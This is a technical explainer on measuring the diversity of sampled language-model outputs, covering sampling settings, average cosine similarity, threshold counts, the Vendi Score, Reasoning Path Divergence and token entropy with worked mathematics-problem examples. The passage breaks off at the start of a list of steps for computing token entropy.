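# Measuring the diversity of sampled language-model outputs with average cosine similarity, token entropy and Self-BLEU

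## What diversity means here, and how the sample is drawn

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Its output depends partly on chance, so asking it the same question twice may produce two different answers. Output diversity is how much such answers differ. Researchers mostly measure it in one of three ways. They turn each answer into a vector and average the similarity between the vectors (average cosine similarity), they measure how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens at each step (token entropy), or they count the word sequences the answers share (Self-BLEU). All three take little compute and need no human reader. It is much less clear what a high or low value implies about how a model solves problems, especially in mathematics, where two solutions may look nothing alike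 and still use the same idea.

### How a model produces its outputs

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. For any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. In sampling, the software that runs the model draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats until the output ends. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling as a chain of decisions. The state at step h consists of the prompt and the h − 1 tokens already written, and the model maps that state to a distribution over the next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the output gets longer.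 If every token had a probability of 0.9, a particular output of 200 tokens would turn up less than once in a billion draws. Two long outputs therefore seldom match word for word, and comparing them requires a measure of partial similarity.

Temperature and top-p change how tokens are drawn without changing the model. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, while 0.6 makes them roughly 73, 23 and 4 percent. Top-p then keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a set threshold, and discards the rest. At temperature 0.6 the first two tokens already total 96 percent, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the third and rescales the others to 76 and 24 percent. Two independent draws at this position would differ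 54 percent of the time at temperature 1, and 36 percent of the time at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), the software always takes the most probable token, so the samples have no diversity to measure.

A sample set is the N outputs drawn from one model for one prompt. In mathematics, an output normally contains a reasoning path, the written steps from the question to the answer. Many recent models first write a long reasoning trace between special markers, then a short, clean solution for the reader.

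### Why people measure it

People often sample many outputs from a language model and keep one, chosen by a checking program or by taking the most frequent final answer. The extra outputs don't help if they all fail in the same way. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wider range of approaches improves results. They prompted three models to solve problems using prescribed approaches, then built candidate sets of equal size that covered one approach or several. Sets that covered more approaches did better, both when a majority vote chose the answer and when a selector picked a single candidate.

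Variety also matters for its own sake in some uses. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, want models to stand in for human users in conversation, and simulated users who all talk alike would represent real users poorly.

Researchers often treat a high pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k outputs is correct, as a sign of diversity. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Diversity* that pass@k also depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. For example, a model with only one way of attacking a problem, which works one time in ten, has a 97 percent chance of solving that problem at least once in 32 attempts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar effect in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which compares 13 versions of the open model Olmo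 3. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, every version solved 94 to 97 percent of problems within 16 attempts, although a single attempt succeeded 56 percent of the time for the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and 93 percent of the time for the version with full reasoning training.

Much of the recent worry about diversity comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each of the model's final answers is right and the update makes the right outputs more probable. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For every prompt, it draws a group of outputs, often eight, and gives each a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each output's score. With six right outputs out of eight, each right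 one scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The sign and size of each score set the direction and strength of that output's effect on the update.

Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, point out that all correct outputs in a group get the same score, however common or rare their route to the answer. If five of six correct outputs took the model's most common route, training reinforces that route five times and the other route once. Gai and colleagues prove a related result in a simplified setting, where training starts from a fixed sample of outputs. Correct outputs that were initially more probable are more likely to gain from training, and the gain is proportional to the starting probability. Proportional growth doesn't change the ratio between two correct routes, so in that setting the narrowing among correct outputs has to come from routes that the sample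 misses. A route that a model takes 5 percent of the time is absent from about two thirds of groups of eight outputs.

This worry predates RLVR. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people would prefer, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were substantially less diverse. The study used several diversity measures. Kirk and Mediratta's conference slides list a count of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens), the similarity of sentence embeddings, and a classifier that judges whether two outputs contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues still use all three and add a fourth.

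*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes diversity in a model's next-token predictions from diversity in its generated outputs. Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently. Token entropy measures prediction diversity, while Self-BLEU and average cosine similarity measure output diversity.

### Wording, meaning and strategy

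Ask a model to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and suppose that three of its outputs run as follows.

| Label | Output |
|---|---|
| A1 | sum the list by pairing the ends to get 55 |
| A2 | first plus last is eleven so five pairs make 55 |
| B | sum the list by applying the formula to get 55 |

A1 and A2 describe the same strategy of pairing 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on, so that each pair sums to 11, then multiplying 11 by five. Each has ten words, but the only one they share is the answer. B applies the formula n(n + 1)/2 with n = 10, a different strategy, but eight of its ten words appear in the same positions in A1. So the two outputs with the most similar wording, A1 and B, use different strategies.

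Lee and colleagues found the same reversal in real outputs. Two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra. A third used a different method but shared notation with one of them. Word overlap and embedding similarity both rated the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than the pair that shared notation.

Differences in wording are the easiest to define because they depend only on the text. Differences in meaning are vaguer. In practice, "same meaning" is shorthand for "close together according to an encoder", a model that converts a text into a vector (its embedding) and places texts with similar content near each other. The three outputs above are about the same list and assert the same total, so an encoder could reasonably place them close together. If A1 ended in 54 instead, it would assert something different with nine words out of ten unchanged.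 Strategy is a finer distinction than wording or meaning, because two solutions can make the same claim about the same object using different mathematics. Lee and colleagues call this approach-level diversity. This report calls it strategy diversity and counts it only among correct solutions. It uses surface diversity for differences in wording, notation, layout or level of detail.

A1 and B count as different here because A1 works with the pairs, while B applies the formula without deriving it. A strict reader might group them together, since the usual proof of the formula is the pairing argument. Real solutions can also be hard to classify. When Lee and colleagues showed pairs of correct solutions to two annotators each, the annotators agreed 80 percent of the time on whether the two solutions used the same strategy.

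### How many outputs, and at what temperature

Researchers differ in how they draw the sample set and what they do with it before computing a metric, and for that reason alone their numbers are often not comparable.

| Study | Outputs drawn per prompt | Outputs scored | How scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 32 at temperature 1.0 | correct ones only | per problem, then averaged |
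| Fu and colleagues | 32 | exactly eight correct ones per model | per problem, then averaged |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 16 at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | all 16, then the correct ones alone | per prompt, then averaged |
| Li and colleagues | 32 at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | correct ones only | "at the dataset level" |
| Kang and colleagues | 8 | all | per dialogue, then averaged |

The number of outputs, N, affects some metrics more than others. An average over pairs has the same expected value for eight outputs as for 32, but the larger set gives a steadier estimate (it has 496 pairs against 28, although the pairs overlap and so are not independent evidence). Self-BLEU in its usual form compares each output with all the others at once. Each additional output gives phrases another chance to match, so the value tends to rise with N even when the model stays the same. Kang and colleagues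 avoid this by comparing two outputs at a time and averaging. Counts of different strategies also grow with N. A strategy that accounts for 5 percent of a model's correct outputs appears in about a third of sample sets of eight, 56 percent of sets of 16, 81 percent of sets of 32 and 96 percent of sets of 64. Lee and colleagues drew 64 outputs per problem to find out how many strategies a model covers.

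They drew those 64 at temperature 1.0, to catch as much of the range as possible, and measured accuracy on 32 outputs at 0.7, which is common practice. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that accuracy and coverage describe the model under different settings. A user who samples at 0.7 can expect the reported accuracy but not necessarily the reported coverage.

Gai and colleagues note that raising the temperature can increase pass@k but often lowers pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

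Comparing models is also difficult because their recommended temperatures may differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version of Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6, though the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same temperature is the natural choice for a controlled comparison, but here it probably reduces the base model's variety more than that of the trained versions, whose distributions tend to be peaked already. In that case, the measured gap between them is smaller than it would be at each model's recommended setting. Since no temperature is neutral, the best a researcher can do is report the setting and, where compute allows, repeat the measurement at a second one.

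### Which outputs count

A sample set usually contains mistakes, and mistakes are diverse. For example, there are few ways to give the sum from 1 to 10 correctly but many ways to get it wrong. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so a metric computed on all outputs will show a harmless loss of diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by computing the average embedding distance over all 16 outputs, then over only the correct ones for prompts that had at least two. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, 83 percent of the drop in diversity persisted among correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38 percent did, so most of the apparent collapse on MBPP came from the removal of errors.

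For mathematics, diversity should normally be measured only among correct outputs. Gai and colleagues argue for this on principle, because nobody wants a model to produce varied errors. The same idea applies to tasks without a checkable answer. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold.

"Correct" nearly always means that the final answer is right. Lee and colleagues tell the model to put its answer in a box, then have a small language model check whether it matches the reference. A right answer can still follow from bad reasoning. Fu and colleagues audited the reasoning behind outputs with correct answers and judged about 93 percent of it logically sound for both of the training methods they compared. The remaining 7 percent may add some spurious variety, since a faulty derivation that reaches the right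 number can look like an original strategy. For the pairs they showed to human annotators, Lee and colleagues checked the intermediate steps by hand and discarded such cases, which is feasible for 80 pairs but not for tens of thousands of outputs.

Scoring only correct outputs can make a more accurate model appear to use a wider range of strategies, simply because more of its outputs are scored. Suppose two models have the same mix of strategies, but one gets 29 of 32 outputs right and the other gets 16. A strategy with a 5 percent share has a 77 percent chance of appearing at least once among the 29 correct outputs, and a 56 percent chance among the 16.

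Fu and colleagues deal with this by matching the number of correct outputs. They keep a problem only if both models produced at least eight correct outputs in their pools of 32, draw eight of the correct outputs at random from each pool, and average over 10,000 draws. Karouzos and colleagues do not match the counts. This matters little for their average distance between pairs, but they also report the Vendi Score, an effective number of dissimilar outputs. The score cannot exceed the number of outputs in the set, so its values among correct outputs are harder to compare between a weak model and a strong one.

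Matching has a price, which is that the hardest problems drop out. Fu and colleagues kept 441 of the 500 problems in their benchmark. Lee and colleagues, in the part of their work that compares training methods, kept only problems on which every version of their smaller model, including the untrained one, had at least 16 correct solutions. Results of this kind hold for problems that all the models can solve fairly reliably. It is unclear how far they carry over to harder ones, and there is reason to expect a difference. Karouzos and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces the model kept 36 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was right 92 percent of the time, and 54 percent on geometry problems, where it was right half the time. (Those figures include the wrong outputs, which may explain part of the gap.)

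Some problems are too easy to be informative because they have only one sensible solution. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct strategies that a mid-sized model could carry out. They found 9 among the 1,319 in GSM8K, compared with roughly a third of the MATH training set and almost half of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Even a perfectly flexible solver should therefore get a low diversity score on GSM8K.

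Removing duplicates can erase the very effect under study. Suppose that one model, asked for the sum from 1 to 10, produces A1 six times, A2 once and B once. Of the 28 pairs in that sample set, 13 consist of different texts, or 46 percent. A second model produces A1 three times, A2 three times and B twice, and 75 percent of its pairs differ. After duplicates are removed, each model has the same three outputs and 100 percent of its pairs differ, so the first model's tendency to repeat itself no longer shows. Filters for near-duplicates have the same effect on long outputs, which rarely repeat word for word. A copy should be removed only when the sampling setup caused it, for example when a cache returned a stored output where the model should have drawn a new one.

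### Which part of the text, and across which prompts

For models that write a reasoning trace, the researcher has to choose what text to compare. Karouzos and colleagues delete the trace and score only what follows it, stating that they measure the diversity of final answers, not of reasoning paths. Fu and colleagues keep the trace. The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, because five quite different traces may end in the same standard write-up.

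Karouzos and colleagues also ran their reasoning models with the trace suppressed, by starting each output with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and by 32 percent on the geometry problems, but the diversity of the final text barely changed on most tasks. So the trace did not cause the similarity among the final texts. Their protocol does not address how varied the traces themselves were.

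The trace is the natural text to use for studying strategy, but it is hard to work with. It is often longer than an encoder can take in, and it contains false starts. A trace that begins with the formula, abandons it and finishes by pairing the ends shows two strategies if the reader counts the abandoned attempt, and one if the reader counts only the outcome. The written solution is shorter and cleaner, but it may leave out the key step.

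Researchers often strip the final answer, whichever text they keep. All correct outputs to a mathematics problem contain the same answer, usually in the same format, so leaving it in makes every pair look a little more alike. The answer is part of the shared scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions contain whatever their strategy, such as the restated question.

Lee and colleagues estimate how much wording correct solutions share by finding, for each word of a solution, the fraction of correct solutions that contain it, then averaging over words and solutions. The median over their annotated problems was 61 percent. The same calculation on A1, A2 and B gives 56 percent, and deleting "to get 55" and "make 55" lowers this only to 49 percent. Stripping answers is therefore worth doing, but most of the shared wording remains. The case for stripping is weaker when the sample set includes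 wrong outputs, because the answer may be the only real disagreement between two outputs.

The last choice is how to combine the results from many prompts into one score. The usual way is to score each prompt's samples separately and average the scores, as Kang and colleagues do with Self-BLEU over roughly a thousand Reddit conversations. The alternative is to pool the outputs from all prompts and compute the metric once, but this is close to meaningless for a metric that averages over pairs. If a model gives eight identical outputs to each of 30 problems, the pool holds 240 outputs and 28,680 pairs, of which only 840, or 3 percent, come from the same problem. The other 97 percent compare solutions to different problems, which differ because the problems do, so a model with no diversity would get a fairly high diversity score.

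Published descriptions do not always make clear which procedure the researchers followed. Li and colleagues report Self-BLEU, distinct two-word sequences and cosine similarity "at the dataset level" for correct solutions to the AIME 2024 competition. That phrase fits pooling the solutions to all problems and comparing solutions within each problem before averaging equally well. They probably did the latter, because the model they trained with GRPO had an average cosine of 0.97, which would be surprising if most pairs joined solutions to unrelated problems.

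Comparing outputs across prompts can be informative when done deliberately. Kirk and colleagues measured per-input diversity, among several outputs to one prompt, and cross-input diversity, among outputs to different prompts. Cross-input diversity is low when a model has a house style, such as opening every reply with the same phrase. They found that RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity.

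## Average cosine similarity between reasoning paths

Researchers use average cosine similarity to compare the content of outputs, not just their wording. Each output has an embedding, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and two outputs count as similar when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

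### The calculation

For one model, the procedure has four steps.

1. Pass each of the N outputs for a prompt through the encoder to get N vectors.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. The cosine between two of these unit vectors is their dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results.
3. Compute the cosine for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of outputs and take the average.
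4. Do the same for every other prompt and average the per-prompt results.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) follow these steps to compare training methods in *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR*. They report the average cosine distance, which is one minus the average cosine similarity, so a higher number in their tables means more diversity.

Suppose an encoder produces vectors with two entries, and three outputs receive (3, 4), (8, 6) and (2, 0). The lengths are 5, 10 and 2, so the unit vectors are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The three pairwise cosines are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, and their average is 0.787.

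There is a shortcut that skips the pairs. Call the average cosine c, and let m be the mean of the N unit vectors. The sum of the unit vectors is N times m, so its squared length is N²|m|². That squared length is also the total of all N² dot products between the vectors. N of these pair a vector with itself and equal 1. The other N(N − 1) include every pair of different outputs twice, so they add up to N(N − 1)c. Therefore

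N²|m|² = N + N(N − 1)c, which gives c = (N|m|² − 1)/(N − 1).

In the example, m is (0.8, 0.467), its squared length is 0.858, and (3 × 0.858 − 1)/2 is 0.787 again.

The shortcut saves little time on ordinary sample sets, because encoding the text is the slow part. *SD-E²* (Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou, 2026), which trains small models to write several strategies for each problem, reports about 0.30 seconds per training step for the encoder and 0.01 for the cosines. Rearranging the formula shows that 1 − c, the average cosine distance, equals the sum of the squared distances from the unit vectors to their mean, divided by N − 1. This is the sample variance summed over all dimensions. Average cosine distance therefore measures how far the outputs spread around their mean, but not how they are arranged around it.

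Software often returns the cosines as an N-by-N table with ones on the diagonal. Averaging the whole table gives |m|² instead of c, which in the example is 0.858 instead of 0.787. The error shrinks as N grows, so this mistake makes a small sample set look less diverse than a large one from the same model.

Step 4 matters when problems differ in how many correct outputs they have. A problem with 30 correct outputs has 435 pairs, while one with three correct outputs has three pairs. Suppose their average cosines are 0.98 and 0.80. Averaging problem by problem gives 0.89. Averaging over all 438 pairs gives 0.98, and the harder problem has almost no influence. (A problem with fewer than two correct outputs has no pairs and drops out either way.)

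### Choosing an encoder

The encoder determines what counts as similar, and studies use very different ones. Li, Goncharova and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose encoder with about 22 million parameters, as do Mishra and colleagues. Li, Chen and colleagues use the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 embedding family, and Lee and colleagues use the 8-billion-parameter one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses both EmbeddingGemma-300m, a dedicated encoder, and the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that was not trained to place similar texts close together.

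Changing the encoder does not always change the ranking. In that analysis of 1,560 outputs, training methods that produced more varied wording and equations also had lower average similarity with both kinds of vector. This is a fairly weak test, because two encoders could agree when comparing averages for whole methods and still disagree about most individual problems.

None of these encoders specialises in mathematics. Lee and colleagues found few mathematical encoders that could take long inputs, so they tried two code encoders as the nearest substitute. They also tried BGE-M3 and a commercial encoder from OpenAI, and reached the same conclusions about the metric with all of them.

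### Long outputs

Every encoder has a maximum input length and usually cuts off text beyond it without warning. A reasoning trace can easily run to several thousand tokens. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 keeps only the first 256 tokens, while EmbeddingGemma accepts about 2,000, BGE-M3 about 8,000 and the Qwen3 embedding models about 32,000.

Li, Goncharova and colleagues let their Qwen2.5 models write up to 8,000 tokens per solution and encoded the solutions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. If they kept the encoder's default input limit, it processed only about the first 3 percent of an 8,000-token solution. Their average cosines would then measure how similar the openings are. Openings reveal little about strategy because models tend to use them to restate the question and set up notation. The metric would therefore miss differences that appear after the first paragraph and would rate solutions as diverse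 when only their openings differ.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) embedded the separate steps of a reasoning trace and compared each with the trace's final conclusion. The first step was highly similar to the conclusion, and the similarity remained when the trace was cut into chunks as long as the first step to check whether step length was responsible. This is weak evidence that the opening of a truncated trace can represent the strategy of the whole. A first step and a conclusion discuss the same problem and quantities, so their vectors would be close even if the opening gave no hint of the method.

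Anyone using a short-input encoder can first count how many outputs exceed its input limit. If many do, the options are to switch to an encoder that accepts longer inputs, compare only the short written solutions, or split each output into passages and average the passage embeddings.

Splitting outputs into passages and averaging the passage embeddings can make the outputs look much more alike, because averaging preserves what the passages have in common while partly cancelling their differences. Suppose that the embeddings have unit length and any two have a cosine of 0.6, whether or not they come from the same output. Two outputs of one passage each then have a cosine of 0.6. If each output instead has ten passages, the dot product between the two averaged vectors is still 0.6, but averaging shortens both vectors to a squared length of (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.64. The cosine rises to 0.6/0.64,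 or about 0.94, even though the passages are no more similar to each other.

Many encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, average the vectors of individual tokens, so something similar probably happens even without splitting. This makes length a confounder. If a training method doubles the length of a model's solutions, their average cosine similarity may rise for that reason alone. Researchers comparing models with very different output lengths should check for this, for example by cutting all texts to equal length.

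The other option is to embed small pieces and keep them separate. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, argue that a single vector for a long solution mixes its overall strategy with computational details and narrative style. They start instead from summaries of the individual steps, as described at the end of this section.

### Why the values crowd near 1

Solutions to the same mathematics problem nearly always have a very high average cosine similarity. Li, Chen and colleagues compared only correct outputs and found these average cosine distances for GRPO and their own method, PACS.

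| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.0260 | 0.0266 |
| Qwen3-4B, PACS | 0.0278 | 0.0300 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 0.0217 | 0.0249 |
| Qwen3-8B, PACS | 0.0272 | 0.0392 |

These correspond to average cosines between 0.961 and 0.978. Li, Goncharova and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and measured average cosines of 0.973 for GRPO and 0.923 for their modified version, which favours correct outputs that the model was less confident in.

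Cosine similarity between reasoning paths is high partly because correct solutions share much of their structure, and partly because of the encoder. Developers mostly train encoders for search, which requires separating texts about different things, so two solutions to the same quadratic are treated as almost duplicates. Encoders also differ in the range of cosines they produce. Some give unrelated texts cosines close to 0, while the E5 family rarely gives any two texts a cosine below about 0.7.

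This is why raw values from different encoders are not comparable. For example, two encoders might both give a sample set an average cosine similarity of 0.97, while solutions to unrelated problems average 0.05 with the first encoder and 0.75 with the second. The sample set's cosine distance (1 − 0.97 = 0.03) is then about 3 percent of the distance between unrelated solutions with the first encoder and 12 percent with the second. Readers can see this difference only if they also have the averages for unrelated solutions.

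Li, Chen and colleagues attribute their low scores to "the rigid nature of mathematical solutions". That could be right, but an encoder that is largely insensitive to method would also give low scores to solutions that used many methods. To separate the two explanations, one can use the same encoder to measure the distance between paraphrases of one solution, between solutions that people have judged to use different strategies, and between solutions to different problems. If paraphrases are as far apart as solutions that use different strategies, the encoder is unsuitable for this purpose, as Lee and colleagues found for the one they tested.

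Crowding near 1 also makes the same difference look large or small depending on how it is stated. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the distance of 0.0392 for PACS is 57 percent higher than the 0.0249 for GRPO, but as cosines, 0.961 is only 1.5 percent lower than 0.975. The 57 percent figure is more sensible, since only the distance to 1 carries information here, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter to a user. The smallest gap in the table, 0.0018 for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, is an average over just 30 problems. It would need a confidence interval, computed by resampling problems rather than pairs, before it could support any conclusion.

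### What the average hides

Even with a perfect encoder, an average would throw away the arrangement of the outputs. Take two invented sample sets of four outputs each.

In the paired set, outputs 1 and 2 are identical, outputs 3 and 4 are identical, and each output in the first pair has a cosine of 0.4 with each output in the second. Two of the six cosines are 1 and four are 0.4, so the average is 0.6. In the even set, any two outputs have a cosine of 0.6, so the average is also 0.6.

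The paired set has two groups and the even set has four. If the encoder tracked strategy, a user who wanted several independent attempts at a hard problem would prefer the even set. But both sets have the same average cosine, and reading the formula as a variance doesn't distinguish them either, because they have the same spread around their centre.

A change of encoder can also reverse which set appears more diverse. If the cosine in the even set were raised to 0.62, the paired set, which averages 0.60, would be the more diverse of the two by the usual reading. A second encoder whose cosines are the squares of these would rank every pair of outputs in the same order. But the paired set would then average 0.44, because its cosines would be 1 and 0.16, and the even set would average 0.38, making the even set the more diverse one.

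### Counting outputs beyond a threshold

One fix is to count how many outputs differ from one another by more than a fixed amount. Mishra and colleagues go through the texts in order and keep each one only if its cosine similarity with every text already kept is at most a threshold, 0.80 by default. The number of texts kept is the unique count. At that threshold, the count is 2 for the paired set and 4 for the even set, as desired.

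The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the paired set still has a count of 2, because the similarity between its groups is 0.4. The even set drops to 1, because every output has a similarity of 0.6 to the one kept first, so the ranking of the two sets reverses. Mishra and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the encoder. They tried values from 0.70 to 0.90 and recommend the smallest one that improves uniqueness without reducing the accuracy of the model being trained. This is a reasonable way to tune a training signal, but it does not show that two texts on opposite sides of the threshold use different methods. Showing that would require checking them against labelled solutions.

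The order of the texts can also matter. Suppose text Y has a cosine of 0.85 with both X and Z, while X and Z have a cosine of 0.70. If the rule starts with X, it keeps X, drops Y and keeps Z, for a count of 2. If it starts with Y, it drops X and Z, for a count of 1.

In *SD-E²*, the model writes several strategies inside one output, each in its own marked block with a reasoning part and a result, and the encoder receives the reasoning parts. The same rule would work on a set of separately sampled outputs, but the threshold might not carry over. Li, Goncharova and colleagues used the same encoder, All-MiniLM-L6-v2, and got average cosines of 0.92 and 0.97 for whole solutions. A threshold of 0.80 would put most such solutions into a single group, even if their strategies differed.

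Mishra and colleagues report that their trained model finds an average of 9.8 "semantically distinct strategies" per question on GSM8K. This figure counts every block the model wrote with both parts filled in, including any that the threshold would have merged. The outputs averaged 291 tokens, or about 30 tokens per block including markup. Some of the blocks may well be different strategies, but a model could also write ten blocks by rewording three strategies.

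### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score, which Karouzos and colleagues report alongside their average distance, needs no threshold. It starts from the N-by-N table of cosines, ones on the diagonal included, and divides every entry by N. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are N numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Each is the share of the set's total that lies along one of N perpendicular directions in the space of embeddings. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

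Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where λ runs over the eigenvalues and a zero share contributes nothing.

If all outputs are identical, one share is 1 and the score is 1. If all are perpendicular to one another, every share is 1/N and the score is N. Between these extremes, the score acts as an effective number of different outputs.

For the paired set, the shares are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi Score of 1.84. For the even set, they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 2.56. The largest share is 0.7 in both cases because it equals |m|², which is 0.7 for a set with an average cosine of 0.6. The average cosine depends on that share but not on how the remaining 0.3 is divided, which the Vendi Score also takes into account.

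| Measure | Paired set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unique count, threshold 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Unique count, threshold 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 1.84 | 2.56 |

The scores are below 2 and 4 because the outputs in different groups still resemble each other. The paired set would score exactly 2 if its two groups were perpendicular. The Vendi Score is therefore not a count of strategies, and crowding among the embeddings makes it even less reliable as one. Sixteen outputs with pairwise cosines of 0.97 score 1.23, even if they use sixteen different methods, because the encoder has already removed most of the differences between them. A training method called DQO uses a related quantity, the determinant of the similarity matrix, to reward spread among embeddings.

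### Reasoning Path Divergence

Counting and eigenvalue methods both use the encoder's vectors as they are. Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), from Ju and colleagues, changes the vectors. It compares two solutions as follows.

A language model (Qwen3-14B) first rewrites each solution as a short, ordered list of step summaries, and an encoder (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) turns each summary into a vector. For two solutions, RPD is the average cosine distance from each step in the shorter list to the nearest step in the longer list.

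Ju and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that asks for the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1). Suppose one solution has two steps and another has three, with these invented distances.

| | Expand the first product | Expand the second product | Add them and read off the constant, −5 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put x = 0 in both products | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
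| Work out 1 × (−2) + 3 × (−1) = −5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The RPD is (0.35 + 0.15)/2 = 0.25. A third solution that also set x = 0, but with a longer explanation, would closely match both steps of the two-step solution, so the RPD between them would be near zero. The calculation starts from the shorter list so that extra explanation in the longer solution adds nothing to the distance. The order of the steps has no effect either, which is sensible when two solutions do the same things in a different sequence.

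Because the formula starts from the shorter list, an extra step in the longer one can lower the RPD even when the method is the same. Suppose the three-step solution ended with a fourth step, "check by putting x = 0". The first row would now have a match at, say, 0.05, and the RPD would fall to 0.10, although the solution still gets its answer by expanding. This could happen often in long reasoning traces, which are full of checks and second attempts. Several steps of the shorter solution may also match the same step of the longer one. When both lists have the same number of steps, the formula doesn't specify which one to start from, even though the two directions can give different values.

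RPD also depends on the model that writes the summaries. If that model describes two different methods as "simplify the expression and find the constant", the encoder gives both summaries the same embedding. Ju and colleagues found that RPD did better than whole-text embeddings, but Lee and colleagues found it no better than counting shared word pairs.

RPD scores one pair of solutions, so scoring a sample set requires combining the pairs. Lee and colleagues average them, which brings back the problem of the paired and even sets. Ju and colleagues wanted to find problems with at least one alternative solution, and they avoided this average because clusters of identical solutions lower it. They instead compute each solution's average RPD from all the others and take the largest of these values. Their concern about clusters was reasonable, because when they had a language model check 1,600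 problems with at least ten solutions each, it judged that for 58 percent of the problems all the solutions followed essentially one strategy.

The average and maximum distances can differ considerably. If nine of ten solutions are identical and the tenth is at distance 0.3 from each of them, only nine of the 45 pairs have a nonzero distance, so the average is 0.06 while the maximum is 0.3. But ten solutions that are all at distance 0.3 from one another also have a maximum of 0.3. A researcher can use the maximum to check whether the set contains an outlier, but would have to count the different solutions to know how many there are.

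## Token entropy

Average cosine similarity compares finished texts, and its value depends on the choice of encoder. Token entropy needs no encoder. Researchers use the name for two different quantities, only one of which is computed from the probabilities the model assigns during generation. Most training software logs that one at every step, so it is often the only diversity measure available for a training run.

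### Next-token entropy and frequency entropy

At position t of an output, the model gives each token j in its vocabulary a probability p_t(j). The next-token entropy at that position is

H_t = −Σ_j p_t(j) ln p_t(j).

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, at about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000. Two equally likely tokens give ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent give 0.90.

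Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that token entropy is a property of the position, not of the token sampled there. For example, the word "so" may be almost certain after one passage but only one of five plausible options after another.

Frequency entropy needs only the text. Pool the outputs, count how often each token v occurs, and divide by the total number of tokens to get its frequency f(v). Then

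H_freq = −Σ_v f(v) ln f(v).

Token entropy measures how evenly the text draws on its vocabulary, and it can entirely miss repetition between outputs. In the example of the three short answers about adding the numbers from 1 to 10, with each word treated as a token, eight copies of A2 contain ten different words in equal proportion, so their frequency entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Four copies of A1 and four of B together also have an entropy of exactly 2.30 nats, although they include two wordings and two strategies instead of one repeated answer.

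In work on reasoning models, "token entropy" nearly always means the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Entropy computed from frequencies in the sampled outputs is more useful when the units counted are larger than tokens, such as opening calculations or phrases that signal a change of plan.

### Computing it, and the effect of temperature

With an open model, the calculation has four steps.

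1. Draw N outputs for a prompt and store their tokens.
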